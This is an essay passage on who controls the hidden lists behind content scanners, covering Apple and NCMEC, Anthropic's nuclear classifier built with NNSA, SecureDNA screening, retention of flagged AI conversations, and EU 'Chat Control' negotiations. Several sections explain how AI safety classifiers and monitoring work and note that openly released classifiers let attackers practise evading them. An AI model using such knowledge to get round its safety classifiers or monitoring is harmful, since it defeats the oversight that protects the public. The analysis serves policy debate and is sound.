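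Besides the list, someone also controls the scanner's software updates, and can use them to change what the scanner does on every device that has it. Abelson and colleagues discuss this in terms of the trusted computing base, the set of hardware, software and people able to break a system's security. On an ordinary phone, it includes the company that makes the operating system. A scanner adds the custodian of the list and everyone who supplies the custodian with material. A hostile state could try to bribe, coerce or hack any of them.

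Whoever controls an app's updates can use them to spy on its users. French and Dutch police took over EncroChat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers, and got its trusted update server to send out an altered version that made messages easy to intercept. Mistakes can also open devices to attack. In 2009, China required computer sellers to install a filter called Green Dam, whose bugs allowed any website a user visited to take control of the computer.

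Defenders of scanning reasonably reply that the makers of operating systems already hold this position. Apple can update the software on every iPhone, and an update could copy everyone's photographs without any list or scanner. The scanner and its list would have come with the operating system, so they would not have created a new route onto the phone. Anyone who uses an iPhone already trusts Apple not to abuse its updates.

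The reply is right about Apple's own technical power, but it doesn't cover the custodians, who previously had no influence over what a phone looked for. Their new power would be much narrower than Apple's, because they could add fingerprints but not run programs or read files. Still, phone owners would have to trust several more organisations, and couldn't take their business elsewhere if one of them performed badly.

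The reply is weakest when a government supplies the scanner and requires phone makers to install it. A scanner inside the operating system could reach everything on the device, although Abelson and colleagues accept that Apple's more limited design could not have. A phone maker would want proof that the government's code contained nothing hidden, and Abelson and colleagues argue that nobody can provide it. They cite a test involving Robert Morris, a chief scientist at the US National Security Agency, who was certain his experts could find any backdoor in a program of fewer than 10,000 lines. James Gosler of Sandia National Laboratories gave them a program of fewer than 3,000 lines, and they failed to find what he had hidden in it.

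## Who keeps the dangerous knowledge behind AI safety classifiers

An auditor allowed to open NCMEC's list can look at each picture and judge whether it belongs there. A company that wants its chatbot to refuse questions about nuclear weapons needs a different kind of list, one that describes how a weapon builder's questions differ from a student's. Few people know enough to write that list, and many of them work for governments that keep the details classified.

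### The nuclear classifier

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and with the department's national laboratories.

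Anthropic and NNSA had worked together since April 2024, when NNSA staff began testing whether Anthropic's AI model, Claude, would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top-secret computing environment. After a year of tests, NNSA drew up a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that a conversation is about building a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and did not share the rest of what it knew. Anthropic then used the indicators to build a classifier.

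NNSA could not release its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic data. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. A harmless one might ask how a hospital disposes of a radioactive tracer. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic then made changes, and they repeated the test.

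Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, the 5.2 percent of concerning prompts it missed made up 3.8 percent of all prompts. About 73 percent of the prompts were therefore concerning (3.8 divided by 5.2), and a test of 300 would have had only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless nuclear question in a hundred would have a 45 percent chance of flagging none of those 80.

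So the zero is weak evidence that students and doctors had nothing to worry about. False alarms did appear when Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real conversations. It flagged people who were only discussing news from the Middle East, though another program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts and did not know it was running. Catching them is better evidence than the synthetic test, because nobody had written those prompts with the classifier in mind. However, Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

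The test was also weak because the classifier and the synthetic prompts both came from NNSA's guidance. If the indicators left out some kind of dangerous question, the test probably left it out too, and a larger sample of prompts would not fix that. Some omissions may be deliberate. An indicator can itself be secret if it reveals which technical problem matters, and NNSA could not have put such an indicator on a list for a private company.

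### The custodian and the company fall out

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using the model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available at the time throughout Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons.

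Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court upheld it (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Neither case was about the nuclear work, and it is unclear whether NNSA still updates the indicators or checks the classifier.

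NNSA's help was voluntary, and either side could end it. Anthropic could keep using the classifier without NNSA, but the classifier's indicators would slowly go out of date, and the company would lose the only partner known to have checked them against classified knowledge. Apple would have had less reason to worry about losing NCMEC, because federal law gives NCMEC its role.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was also advertising in July for its own analysts of nuclear, chemical and biological harm. Such staff make the company less dependent on a government agency, but they also leave it holding more of the dangerous knowledge, with even fewer outsiders able to check its judgment.

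### How this compares with Apple and NCMEC

Each company relies on a body with close ties to the government, and the law stops each from doing the work itself. Apple could not lawfully collect abuse images. The US government reads the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 as restricting weapon design information even when a private person works it out alone.

| | Apple and NCMEC | Anthropic and NNSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
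| What the custodian keeps back | The pictures | Classified knowledge of weapons |
| What the company receives | Fingerprints that nobody can read | Written indicators that its staff can read |
| What the custodian learns about users | Reports on accounts that Apple has confirmed | Nothing from the tests, which used synthetic prompts |
| Check by a second country | Apple required one | None announced |
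| Published audit of the list | Yes, by Concentrix | None |

Anthropic is better placed than Apple in one important respect, because its staff can read the indicators they receive. If NNSA had slipped in an indicator for criticism of American nuclear policy, somebody at Anthropic would probably have noticed, whereas Apple could not have recognised a political picture from its fingerprint. But an indicator about an obscure piece of engineering is harder to judge. Anthropic's staff might suspect that it would catch ordinary research, and NNSA might be unable to explain why it was included.

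Concentrix could check NCMEC's list by looking at every entry. That would not be enough to audit the nuclear indicators, because a sensible indicator can still produce false alarms when a classifier applies it to a student's homework. An auditor would also have to test the classifier.

### Checking DNA orders against a hidden list

Companies that make synthetic DNA can now check orders against a list of hazardous sequences without seeing the list. Laboratories order custom DNA from these companies, and a customer could try to order part of a dangerous virus. The full list might help somebody looking for a hazardous sequence, and the orders themselves may be trade secrets. SecureDNA, a free screening system run by a Swiss foundation, tries to protect both. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes SecureDNA and reports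 a trial on 67 million base pairs (the letters of the genetic code) from companies in the United States, Europe and China.

The system cuts each order into short pieces and checks every piece with a cryptographic query, much like the multiplication in Apple's protocol. Suppose the secret number is 7, so the hazard list stores a dangerous piece numbered 12 as 84. A DNA maker with an order containing piece 12 multiplies it by a random number, say 5, and sends 60 to the key servers. They multiply by 7 and return 420. The DNA maker divides by 5 to get 84 and checks the database for 84. The key servers receive only 60, which reveals nothing about the order.

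No single server needs to store the 7. One can hold a 3 and another a 4, because 60 × 3 and 60 × 4 add up to 420. Someone who broke into only one of the servers still couldn't unscramble the list. In the real system, as in Apple's, nobody knows a practical way for the DNA maker to work back to the secret number. Anyone exploring the list would have to send many queries, which the operators could notice and limit.

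The cryptography lets thousands of companies use the list of hazards without any of them becoming another place it might leak from. It still leaves a custodian, because DNA makers have to trust whoever chose the hazards.

Anthropic and NNSA could not copy this design directly. A computer can compare DNA sequences exactly, and SecureDNA's curators can add likely variants in advance, but a question about weapons can be worded in any number of ways, so a classifier has to interpret its meaning. In principle, the government could instead keep the whole classifier and run it on encrypted conversations, using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that companies are working on this technique for AI models. At present it would be very slow for a large model, and many users would dislike sending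 even encrypted conversations to a nuclear weapons agency.

### Permission to test in Britain

British law made it risky to test whether an image generator could produce CSAM, because a successful test would create an illegal image. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that developers were "legally blocked" from such testing, or faced significant legal risk, and so could not tell when their safeguards failed.

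The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, contains a "technology testing defence" that allows a minister to authorise organisations to test AI models for CSAM, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. When the government proposed the clause, it said it could attach conditions to each authorisation, withdraw it, and charge fees to cover its costs. It also kept the option of making it a crime for testers to break the conditions, punishable by a fine. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, names child-safety charities and technology firms as the intended testers.

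DIGIT wrote prematurely in 2025 that the government had already "approved" them. The Act only gives the minister a power, as the UK government's factsheet of May 2026 confirms. Nobody can rely on the defence until the minister has made regulations and both houses of Parliament have approved them. Section 255 of the Act also lets the minister set most starting dates, and the law firm DWF noted that only a first group of provisions took effect in June. The minister does not appear to have made the testing regulations by early December.

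If they do, Britain will have several bodies with the sort of legal protection that NCMEC has in the United States, and people other than the developer will be able to check its claim that a model refuses to make abuse images. Two charities could test the same model and compare results. NNSA, by contrast, both supplied the indicators for Anthropic's classifier and judged its test results. The British plan is weakest in how testers are chosen. Parliament votes on the regulations but not on each authorisation, so a minister could leave out an organisation that was likely to embarrass the government or a favoured company.

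### Open or secret criteria

Companies usually publish the general rule and hide the detail. Everyone can read that Anthropic forbids using Claude to develop weapons, but only a few people know what makes its classifier block a question about uranium. Publishing the detail could help weapon builders by showing them which questions matter most and how close they can come to the limit without being flagged. But a blocked researcher who can't see the detail can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake or applied a rule she would disagree with.

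Some developers have released whole classifiers for anyone to download. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which judges text by whatever written policy its user supplies. Outsiders can run these classifiers on their own examples and count the mistakes, without asking permission or relying on the company's figures. Cryptographers have a similar tradition. They expect a good system to stay secure when an enemy knows everything about it except the key, and they would rather find out early if it doesn't.

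NNSA and the designers of SecureDNA, by contrast, reasonably favour secrecy for their own lists. Once a list of dangerous materials or viruses is public, it stays public, and its owner cannot replace the facts in it as they could replace a leaked cryptographic key. An open classifier also lets an attacker practise evading it in private, where the company cannot see the attempts and react.

The case for openness is strong for general safety classifiers, which look for things like harassment or threats, because they contain little information that isn't already in libraries. The case for secrecy is strong for the nuclear indicators, but it doesn't rule out outside testing, because outsiders can look for false alarms without knowing the criteria. A professor of nuclear engineering could put a year's worth of exam questions to Claude and count the refusals. If the classifier flags conversations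 silently, as the nuclear one did in its trial, Anthropic would also have to tell her which questions it had flagged, which it could do without revealing any indicators.

Dangerous questions that the classifier misses are much harder for outsiders to check, because they must know which questions are dangerous. A weapons laboratory in another country, such as Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, could write its own prompts and report only how many the classifier missed. This would be roughly equivalent to Apple's two lists, and would help with the problem that NNSA's guidance shaped both the classifier and its test.

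### What a mistake costs the user

Apple built its scanner to report people, whereas most weapons classifiers act on the AI's answer. In documents from 2025, Anthropic describes classifiers that block "uses of concern" in real time. The company accepts many false alarms to do this. It wrote in September 2026 that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 would "continue to block some benign or borderline uses" because it had chosen a wider safety margin for the model's greater hacking skills. With the earlier Fable 5, a biology question could send the user to an older, weaker model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of questions affected "sometimes comically" broad.

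A biology student who gets a worse answer has a fair complaint, but nobody has accused her of anything. The comparison with Apple is weakest here, because blocking does much less harm than reporting. It is therefore acceptable for the custodian of a list used only for blocking to be wrong far more often than NCMEC.

Anthropic also lets some approved users work without these classifiers. This spares them the false alarms, but it helps researchers at well-known laboratories more than independent researchers the company doesn't know.

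A classifier's alarm can lead to something other than a refusal. In its 2025 trial, the nuclear classifier flagged conversations for further review as part of Anthropic's wider search for misuse. In September 2026, the company announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. That may well have been the right decision, but blocking someone is much closer to an accusation than refusing to answer is, and outsiders can't read the criteria Anthropic used.

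### Who can read a flagged conversation

The company that runs the classifier keeps the flagged conversations, which are themselves sensitive. They contain whatever the user typed, and a rival or a spy could learn from a collection of them what people are working on and what the classifier detects.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept everything customers send to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days. The change mainly affected businesses that had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some misuse, such as an espionage campaign, becomes visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read these conversations. When an automated system flags one, a small set of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the rest after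 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

Many business customers disliked this, and in September 2026 Anthropic offered them an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The Stack reports that customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can also hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review. If a person had to review the data, customers wanted that person to be "one of their own", according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

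A bank has good reasons to keep its secrets from an AI company, and its staff may understand a suspicious request better than a stranger would, but they may also have reasons to overlook it. An employer that is misusing the model would be a poor judge of its own conversations, so the arrangement relies on Anthropic's automated checks still working on data the customer controls.

Individual users have less choice. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that the company removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but that if its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, it may keep the chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic applies the same periods to flagged chats on its commercial products. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that also lets the company use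 flagged conversations to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of training.

A false alarm can therefore have consequences long after the answer. If a classifier wrongly flags a question about a missile strike in the news, the chat could stay on file for two years even if the user deletes it, and a reviewer could read it. The score could be kept for another five years after the text is gone, when nobody could check whether it was right.

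Companies have sound reasons to keep some of this. They can't correct a classifier without examples of its mistakes, and someone planning an attack may spread the work over many months. But those reasons apply mainly to conversations that turn out to be dangerous or instructive. Once a reviewer has decided that a chat was harmless and noted the error, the company has little need to keep it with the user's name attached.

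De Mello Barreto suggests legal limits for any system that governments make compulsory. Companies would have to delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it, and users could sue if somebody improperly read or shared their conversations. Users could hardly use this right if they never learned that a reviewer had opened their chat. Anthropic could give them that information from its access log. It already offers eligible organisations their own audit logs, but it does not promise individual users the same in its published rules.

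## Mission creep: how a scanner's purpose can widen

Mission creep can happen even when everyone acts lawfully, through a court order, a new law or a company's business decision, whereas a poisoned list or a hostile update involves somebody breaking the rules.

### Four kinds of widening

Suppose people have accepted a scanner that looks for known abuse pictures and reports them to NCMEC. Its purpose could widen in four ways.

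| What widens | Example | How easily outsiders would notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | The list gains terrorist propaganda | Hardly at all, if the list is secret |
| Methods | The program starts judging new pictures or messages instead of matching known ones | Fairly easily, because phones need new software |
| Recipients | Another agency starts to receive the reports | Hardly at all, because nothing on the phone changes |
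| Compulsion | The state requires scanning that companies used to do by choice | Easily if it passes a law, hardly at all if it issues a secret order |

Widening a scanner's purpose isn't always bad. Since 2021 a British charity has run StopNCII, a service that lets adults fingerprint their own intimate pictures on their phones so that social networks can block copies posted by a vengeful former partner. That extends image matching beyond child abuse, but each user asks for it. The complaint about mission creep is that people agree to one search and are then subjected to another without being asked.

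### The argument and its premises

Abelson and colleagues predicted that a scanner built for child abuse material would come under enormous pressure to look for other things, and that it would be hard to resist. Their argument depends on four premises:

1. A scanner that can search phones for one kind of content can search them for others.
2. Changing what it searches for is cheap, and outsiders can't easily see the change.
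3. Governments will ask for changes.
4. The company that runs the scanner can't keep refusing.

Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best support for the first two. They had built a similar scanner before Apple announced its own, and described it in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, published in 2021. Their prototype checked pictures in encrypted messages against a secret list. It worked, but they warned against using it. In a Washington Post article that August, they explained that the design wasn't specific to child abuse, so a service could swap in any list without its users knowing. They had hoped to find a compromise between encryption and child safety, which makes their warning more persuasive than one from lifelong opponents of scanning.

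The capability alone doesn't lead to misuse, however. Apple's Photos app has recognised dogs, beaches and the like on the phone itself since 2016, and there is no public case of a government forcing Apple to report people based on what the app recognises. The claim that changes are easy to make and hidden fits a new entry on a secret list or a new recipient for reports. It fits less well when a scanner switches from matching known content to judging new content, because researchers can find a new model on a phone, as Ygvar found NeuralHash.

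Few people doubt that governments will ask companies to widen what a scanner looks for. Kulshrestha and Mayer pointed out that WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, already matched content to find dissident material, and that Russia had fined American platforms for leaving up posts about protests. Democracies also make demands of technology companies. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud data, and the public learned of the order only through newspaper reports the next month.

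The main disagreement is over whether a company can keep refusing government requests. Suppose 20 governments each have a 2 percent chance of succeeding in any given year. The chance that all of them fail for ten years is 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or slightly less than 2 percent. If each has only a 0.1 percent chance, it is 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 82 percent. The answer therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows. The calculation also assumes that the requests are independent, which they aren't. Refusing one government in public makes it easier for a company to refuse the next, and giving in once shows other governments that it is able to comply.

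Apple's history gives some support to both sides. In 2016 a US court ordered it to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple refused, arguing that the law didn't allow a court to make it write new software that would defeat its own security. The FBI dropped the case after someone else unlocked the phone. In 2025 Apple responded to the British order by withdrawing its optional end-to-end encryption from the UK rather than building a way in, so British users still lost the protection.

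A scanner would weaken Apple's 2016 argument that the tool the government wanted didn't exist. With a scanner in place, a government could ask Apple to add one more fingerprint to the list without asking it to write any software. Apple could still refuse, but it could no longer use that argument.

### Apple's promise and its 2023 letter

In August 2021 Apple published answers to common questions about its scanner, including whether governments could force the company to add pictures unrelated to child abuse. Apple said it would refuse any such demand, as it had refused earlier demands to weaken its users' privacy.

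Two years later Sarah Gardner (2023), head of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, wrote to Apple's chief executive asking the company to honour its original plan. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied the next day that scanning everyone's iCloud data would "inject the potential for a slippery slope of unintended consequences". He said it could create a desire to search encrypted messages and other types of content, and that a system designed for one government could lead to demands from others. He also asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity. Critics had asked Apple much the same question in 2021, and it had answered with its promise to refuse.

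The letter is weaker evidence than critics of scanning sometimes suggest. It mentions no government request or new technical discovery, and Apple had an interest in giving campaigners a principled reason for refusing them. Parts of it also apply better to ordinary server-side scanning than to Apple's design. Still, Apple knew the design better than any outsider, and it no longer presented its promise as sufficient protection.

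The same letter describes how Apple expanded another program that examines pictures on the phone. Communication Safety, which Apple released in December 2021, warned children about nudity in messages. By August 2023 it was on by default for all child accounts and covered video, AirDrop and FaceTime messages. Apple had also added a similar warning for adults and let other companies build the technology into their own apps.

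This expansion met little resistance, probably because the program warns only the person holding the phone and Apple receives nothing. In 2021, critics did object to a plan to notify parents when a child under 13 opened such a picture. They said it could endanger some children at home, and Apple dropped it before release. People seem to tolerate a lot of automatic scanning as long as nobody else learns the result. Who receives the reports therefore matters at least as much as the list, and the same question comes up with AI companies that refer conversations to the police.

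### Cleanfeed and the film studios

In 2004 BT, Britain's largest internet provider, began using a filter called Cleanfeed to block web pages on the IWF's list of child abuse images. The filter worked in two stages, first diverting traffic to any internet address that hosted a listed page, then checking the exact page requested against the list. Most traffic skipped the second stage, which kept the system cheap.

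In 2011 six Hollywood studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. BT opposed the request, but in July the judge, Richard Arnold, decided that it should use Cleanfeed's technology to block the site. He settled the terms of the order in October. BT estimated that compliance would cost about £5,000 at first and £100 for each later update.

The case supports the claims that changing a scanner's target is cheap and that an operator can't always refuse. But the demand came from private companies rather than a government, and the process was public. The studios argued their case in open court, and anyone can read the judge's reasons. BT left the IWF's list unchanged and added a separate one, so even a perfect audit of the IWF would have missed this extension.

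It isn't clear how much difference Cleanfeed made. In 2003, before the filter existed, Parliament had given courts the power to order such blocks, so the studios might have won without it. But because Cleanfeed existed, BT had a harder time arguing that blocking was impractical or too expensive.

British courts extended blocking further, to sites selling counterfeit goods in 2014 and to live streams of football matches in 2017. These uses had little to do with child protection, but they stayed within commercial law. The courts didn't use these powers to block political speech, which is what critics of scanning fear most. Cleanfeed thus clearly shows a blocking system being applied to new content under new legal compulsion, with judges deciding how far to go.

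### Extremist content and Europol's request

In 2016 Farid and the Counter Extremism Project, an American campaign group, announced eGlyph, which applied fingerprinting like PhotoDNA's to extremist pictures, video and audio. The large platforms didn't adopt eGlyph at first, but that December Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of fingerprints of terrorist content.

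Here too, the method spread while the original lists stayed the same. Terrorist material is also harder to police than child abuse images. A child abuse image is illegal for almost anyone to have, but a news programme and a recruiter may both show the same execution video. A match identifies the video but not why somebody posted it, so wrongful removals can increase even if the fingerprints are just as accurate.

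Europol, the EU's police agency, wanted to widen the use of scanning before the EU had even agreed on a scanning law. It met the European Commission in July 2022, and Balkan Insight, a news site, reported on the meeting in September 2023. According to the minutes, Europol wanted all the data that scanning produced, without the proposed EU Centre filtering it first, because even an innocent picture might one day be useful to an investigator. Its officials also suggested using detection for other types of crime. The Commission told them to be realistic, given how sensitive the proposal already was.

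This is the best evidence for the premise that governments will ask. Europol proposed new recipients and new content within three months of the Commission's draft, but it hasn't got what it asked for. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note on the state of the negotiations in June, Europol would have to justify each request for personal data, and the EU Centre would neither forward nor keep "manifestly unfounded" reports. The EU Centre would still forward reports that were wrong but plausible.

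Europol has practical reasons for wanting such data. In March 2026 its director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concern about the lapse of the EU's exemption for voluntary scanning (Agence Europe, *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*). Mission creep often begins when an agency has a real problem and sees a tool that would help.

### Why a scanner might stay narrow

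Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical specialists at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its cyber security arm, answered the critics in July 2022 with *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. The paper gives their own views, not government policy. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, and they objected to debating it in general terms because the risk depends on the details of each design.

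One proposal was to have several child-protection charities supervise the list and the review of matches, so that no single government could turn the scanner against its citizens. The proposal would also have encrypted the matching pictures so that only the charities could see them. This improves on Apple's plan in one way, because company employees would not see anybody's photographs. The charities' supervision would guard against secret additions to the list, but it could do little if a parliament openly changed the scanner's purpose by law.

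Levy and Robinson also discussed software on the phone that would recognise the language of grooming. Later that year, in *Chat Control or Child Protection?*, Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who had helped write the report by Abelson and colleagues, doubted that such technology could do what governments wanted. A program that reads messages for signs of grooming does something very different from one that compares pictures with a list. It would be unfair to call this mission creep, since Levy and Robinson proposed it openly. But the defence that scanning only matches known pictures doesn't apply to grooming detection.

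*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* quotes the Internet Watch Foundation's position from November 2025 that matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. Much of matching's record is good. Companies have matched abuse pictures since 2009, and the Concentrix audit reported no political entries on NCMEC's list. If secret pressure to add other material were as strong as critics expect, fourteen years of matching should have left some trace of it.

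That record comes from servers, however, where governments had less need of the list. Police who want to know who has a certain picture in an unencrypted account can get a warrant and make the company search. With end-to-end encryption the company can't search, and a scanner on the phone might be the only way to find the picture. The pressure on such a scanner would probably be greater than any NCMEC has experienced, although nobody can say by how much.

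### The EU law, 2022 to 2025

On 11 May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that would have required companies to look for known abuse pictures, new abuse pictures and grooming. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, recalls that the original draft also covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which companies would have had to check by client-side scanning. The proposal therefore combined new scanning methods with a new obligation to scan from the start.

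Voluntary scanning already had a temporary legal basis. The Council of the EU explains that messaging companies used to scan under general data protection law, until stricter rules on the confidentiality of communications began to apply to them in December 2020 and made the practice unlawful. An interim regulation allowed it again from August 2021. The regulation was supposed to last three years, until a permanent law replaced it, but in 2024 the EU extended it to 3 April 2026.

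The European Parliament settled its position on the permanent law in November 2023. It would accept compulsory scanning only if a judicial authority approved it, for a limited time and as a last resort. Seven countries in a row failed to broker a common position among the governments, according to EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026), a commentary by a digital rights group. The Council, which represents the governments, did not agree on a negotiating mandate until 26 November 2025. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* notes that the Council deliberately left out mandatory detection orders.

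That was a substantial defeat for mandatory scanning, but Magnus Brunner, the commissioner in charge, still supported it. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that he called the Council's text "a compromise of a compromise of a compromise" and still thought the Commission's proposal was the best. Children's rights groups agreed that the Council hadn't gone far enough.

Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* describes critics' fear that compulsion might return in another form, with platforms scanning "voluntarily" to protect themselves from liability. This is plausible because the provisional text requires a company that finds a risk of child abuse on its service to take measures against it. The company can in principle choose the measures, but if scanning is the easiest way to satisfy a regulator, many companies will choose it. Even when scanning is voluntary for the company,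 its users have no say in it.

### The vote that a majority lost

The interim regulation was due to expire before the permanent one was ready, so in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by two years. Tsai's blog post *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025, with later updates) collects accounts of what followed, several by the campaigner Patrick Breyer. In March 2026 Parliament voted by a majority of one against letting companies use software to assess unknown photographs and messages. It then rejected the whole extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exemption lapsed (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026).

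In June the Council's presidency invited governments to continue with the proposal, while acknowledging that this would be "without precedent" after a rejection by Parliament. The governments adopted their position in July and sent it back for a second reading. At this reading, unlike at the first, Parliament could stop the law only with the votes of more than half of all its members, present or not, which meant 361. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the law and 276 voted against rejecting it, so it passed.

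An amendment to limit scanning to suspects identified by the judiciary failed in the same way, despite 322 votes for it and 255 against. Parliament did exempt encrypted communications, though Breyer calls this symbolic because companies weren't scanning them anyway. The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 is valid until 3 April 2028.

The episode shows why it is hard to keep refusing scanning. Supporters had to succeed only once, but opponents, who won in March, had to win again in July under rules that made winning much harder. Supporters can still fairly say that the EU followed its normal rules for a second reading, and that the law only restored what companies had done for years.

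### The dispute in December 2026

The Council and Parliament are still negotiating the permanent law, and each wants something the other considers dangerous. The table shows their positions on unencrypted private content. It draws on *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* and *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), which summarises the Council's note on the September negotiations.

| Question | Parliament | Governments |
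| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose content may companies search? | Specific users' | Any user's, though some governments might accept searches limited to parts of a service |
| Who has to approve a search? | A judge, in advance | Nobody in advance, though some might accept a later review |
| What may companies look for? | Known material only | At least nine governments want known material, new material and grooming, and others want less |
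| Can the state compel a search? | Yes, if it is targeted | Not under the mandate of November 2025 |

Parliament, usually seen as the defender of privacy in this dispute, wants to compel companies to search. The governments gave up compulsion but want to let companies search far more people, for more kinds of material. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reports that the Council's own lawyers consider general searches of private communications unlawful, even when companies conduct them voluntarily.

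The governments give practical reasons. Spain's representative said that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, and the Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching at scale. France and Hungary insist that any deal include grooming detection. This would put the method with the weakest published evidence into permanent law. Parliament voted against that method by a single vote in March.

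An agreement could easily be wider than either side's position. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that negotiators were discussing a law with both voluntary scanning and broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, since the choice was supposed to be between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

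The protection of encrypted messages isn't secure either. Meister reported in June that the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law, which would probably rule out client-side scanning. The Council's note from the same month instead lists encrypted communications as within the law's scope, but adds that the law would not oblige companies to decrypt anything or create access to it. Under that wording, no government could use the law to demand a scanner, but a company might still install one by choice.

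That gap became important at the end of November. According to the German Bar Association, Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter reports that the association warned this could permit client-side scanning. The association was interpreting a leaked draft, and no large company has announced that it would use such a permission. Still, the idea of scanning on the device had come back about six months after negotiators seemed to have dropped it.

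The governments' ambassadors discussed the talks on 2 December. Reuter, writing that afternoon, mentions no decision and calls it far from certain that negotiators will finish on 8 December as planned. The same day, the Internet Watch Foundation urged Ireland to reach agreement "without delay", saying that children's safety was at risk (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*).

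### Creep, resistance or both

Europe has seen both so far, and the outcome has differed across the four kinds of widening. Resistance has worked best against compulsion. After more than four years of attempts, no general duty to scan has become law, and encrypted messages remain exempt. Europol has not obtained unfiltered data. The range of content covered has hardly widened. The negotiators have agreed to cover instructions on how to groom and abuse children, but the draft is still entirely about child abuse, despite Europol's interest in other crimes.

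The critics' prediction has held up best on scanning methods. The EU's exemption has covered judgments about new pictures and grooming since 2021, and most of the argument is now about whether to make that permanent. The exemption was meant to last three years, but by April 2028 it will have lasted more than six, even allowing for the gap in 2026. Whether this counts as creep depends partly on the starting point. The interim law preserved what companies were already doing before December 2020, but it is also a repeatedly extended exception to the confidentiality rules that took effect that month.

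The premise that an operator can't keep refusing therefore looks too strong as a prediction, though it is about right as a warning. Parliaments, courts and companies have refused repeatedly, and some refusals have held for years. But most were made in public, over laws and court cases that people could read. Europe's experience offers much less evidence about changes that outsiders would hardly notice, such as a new entry on a secret list or a new recipient for reports.

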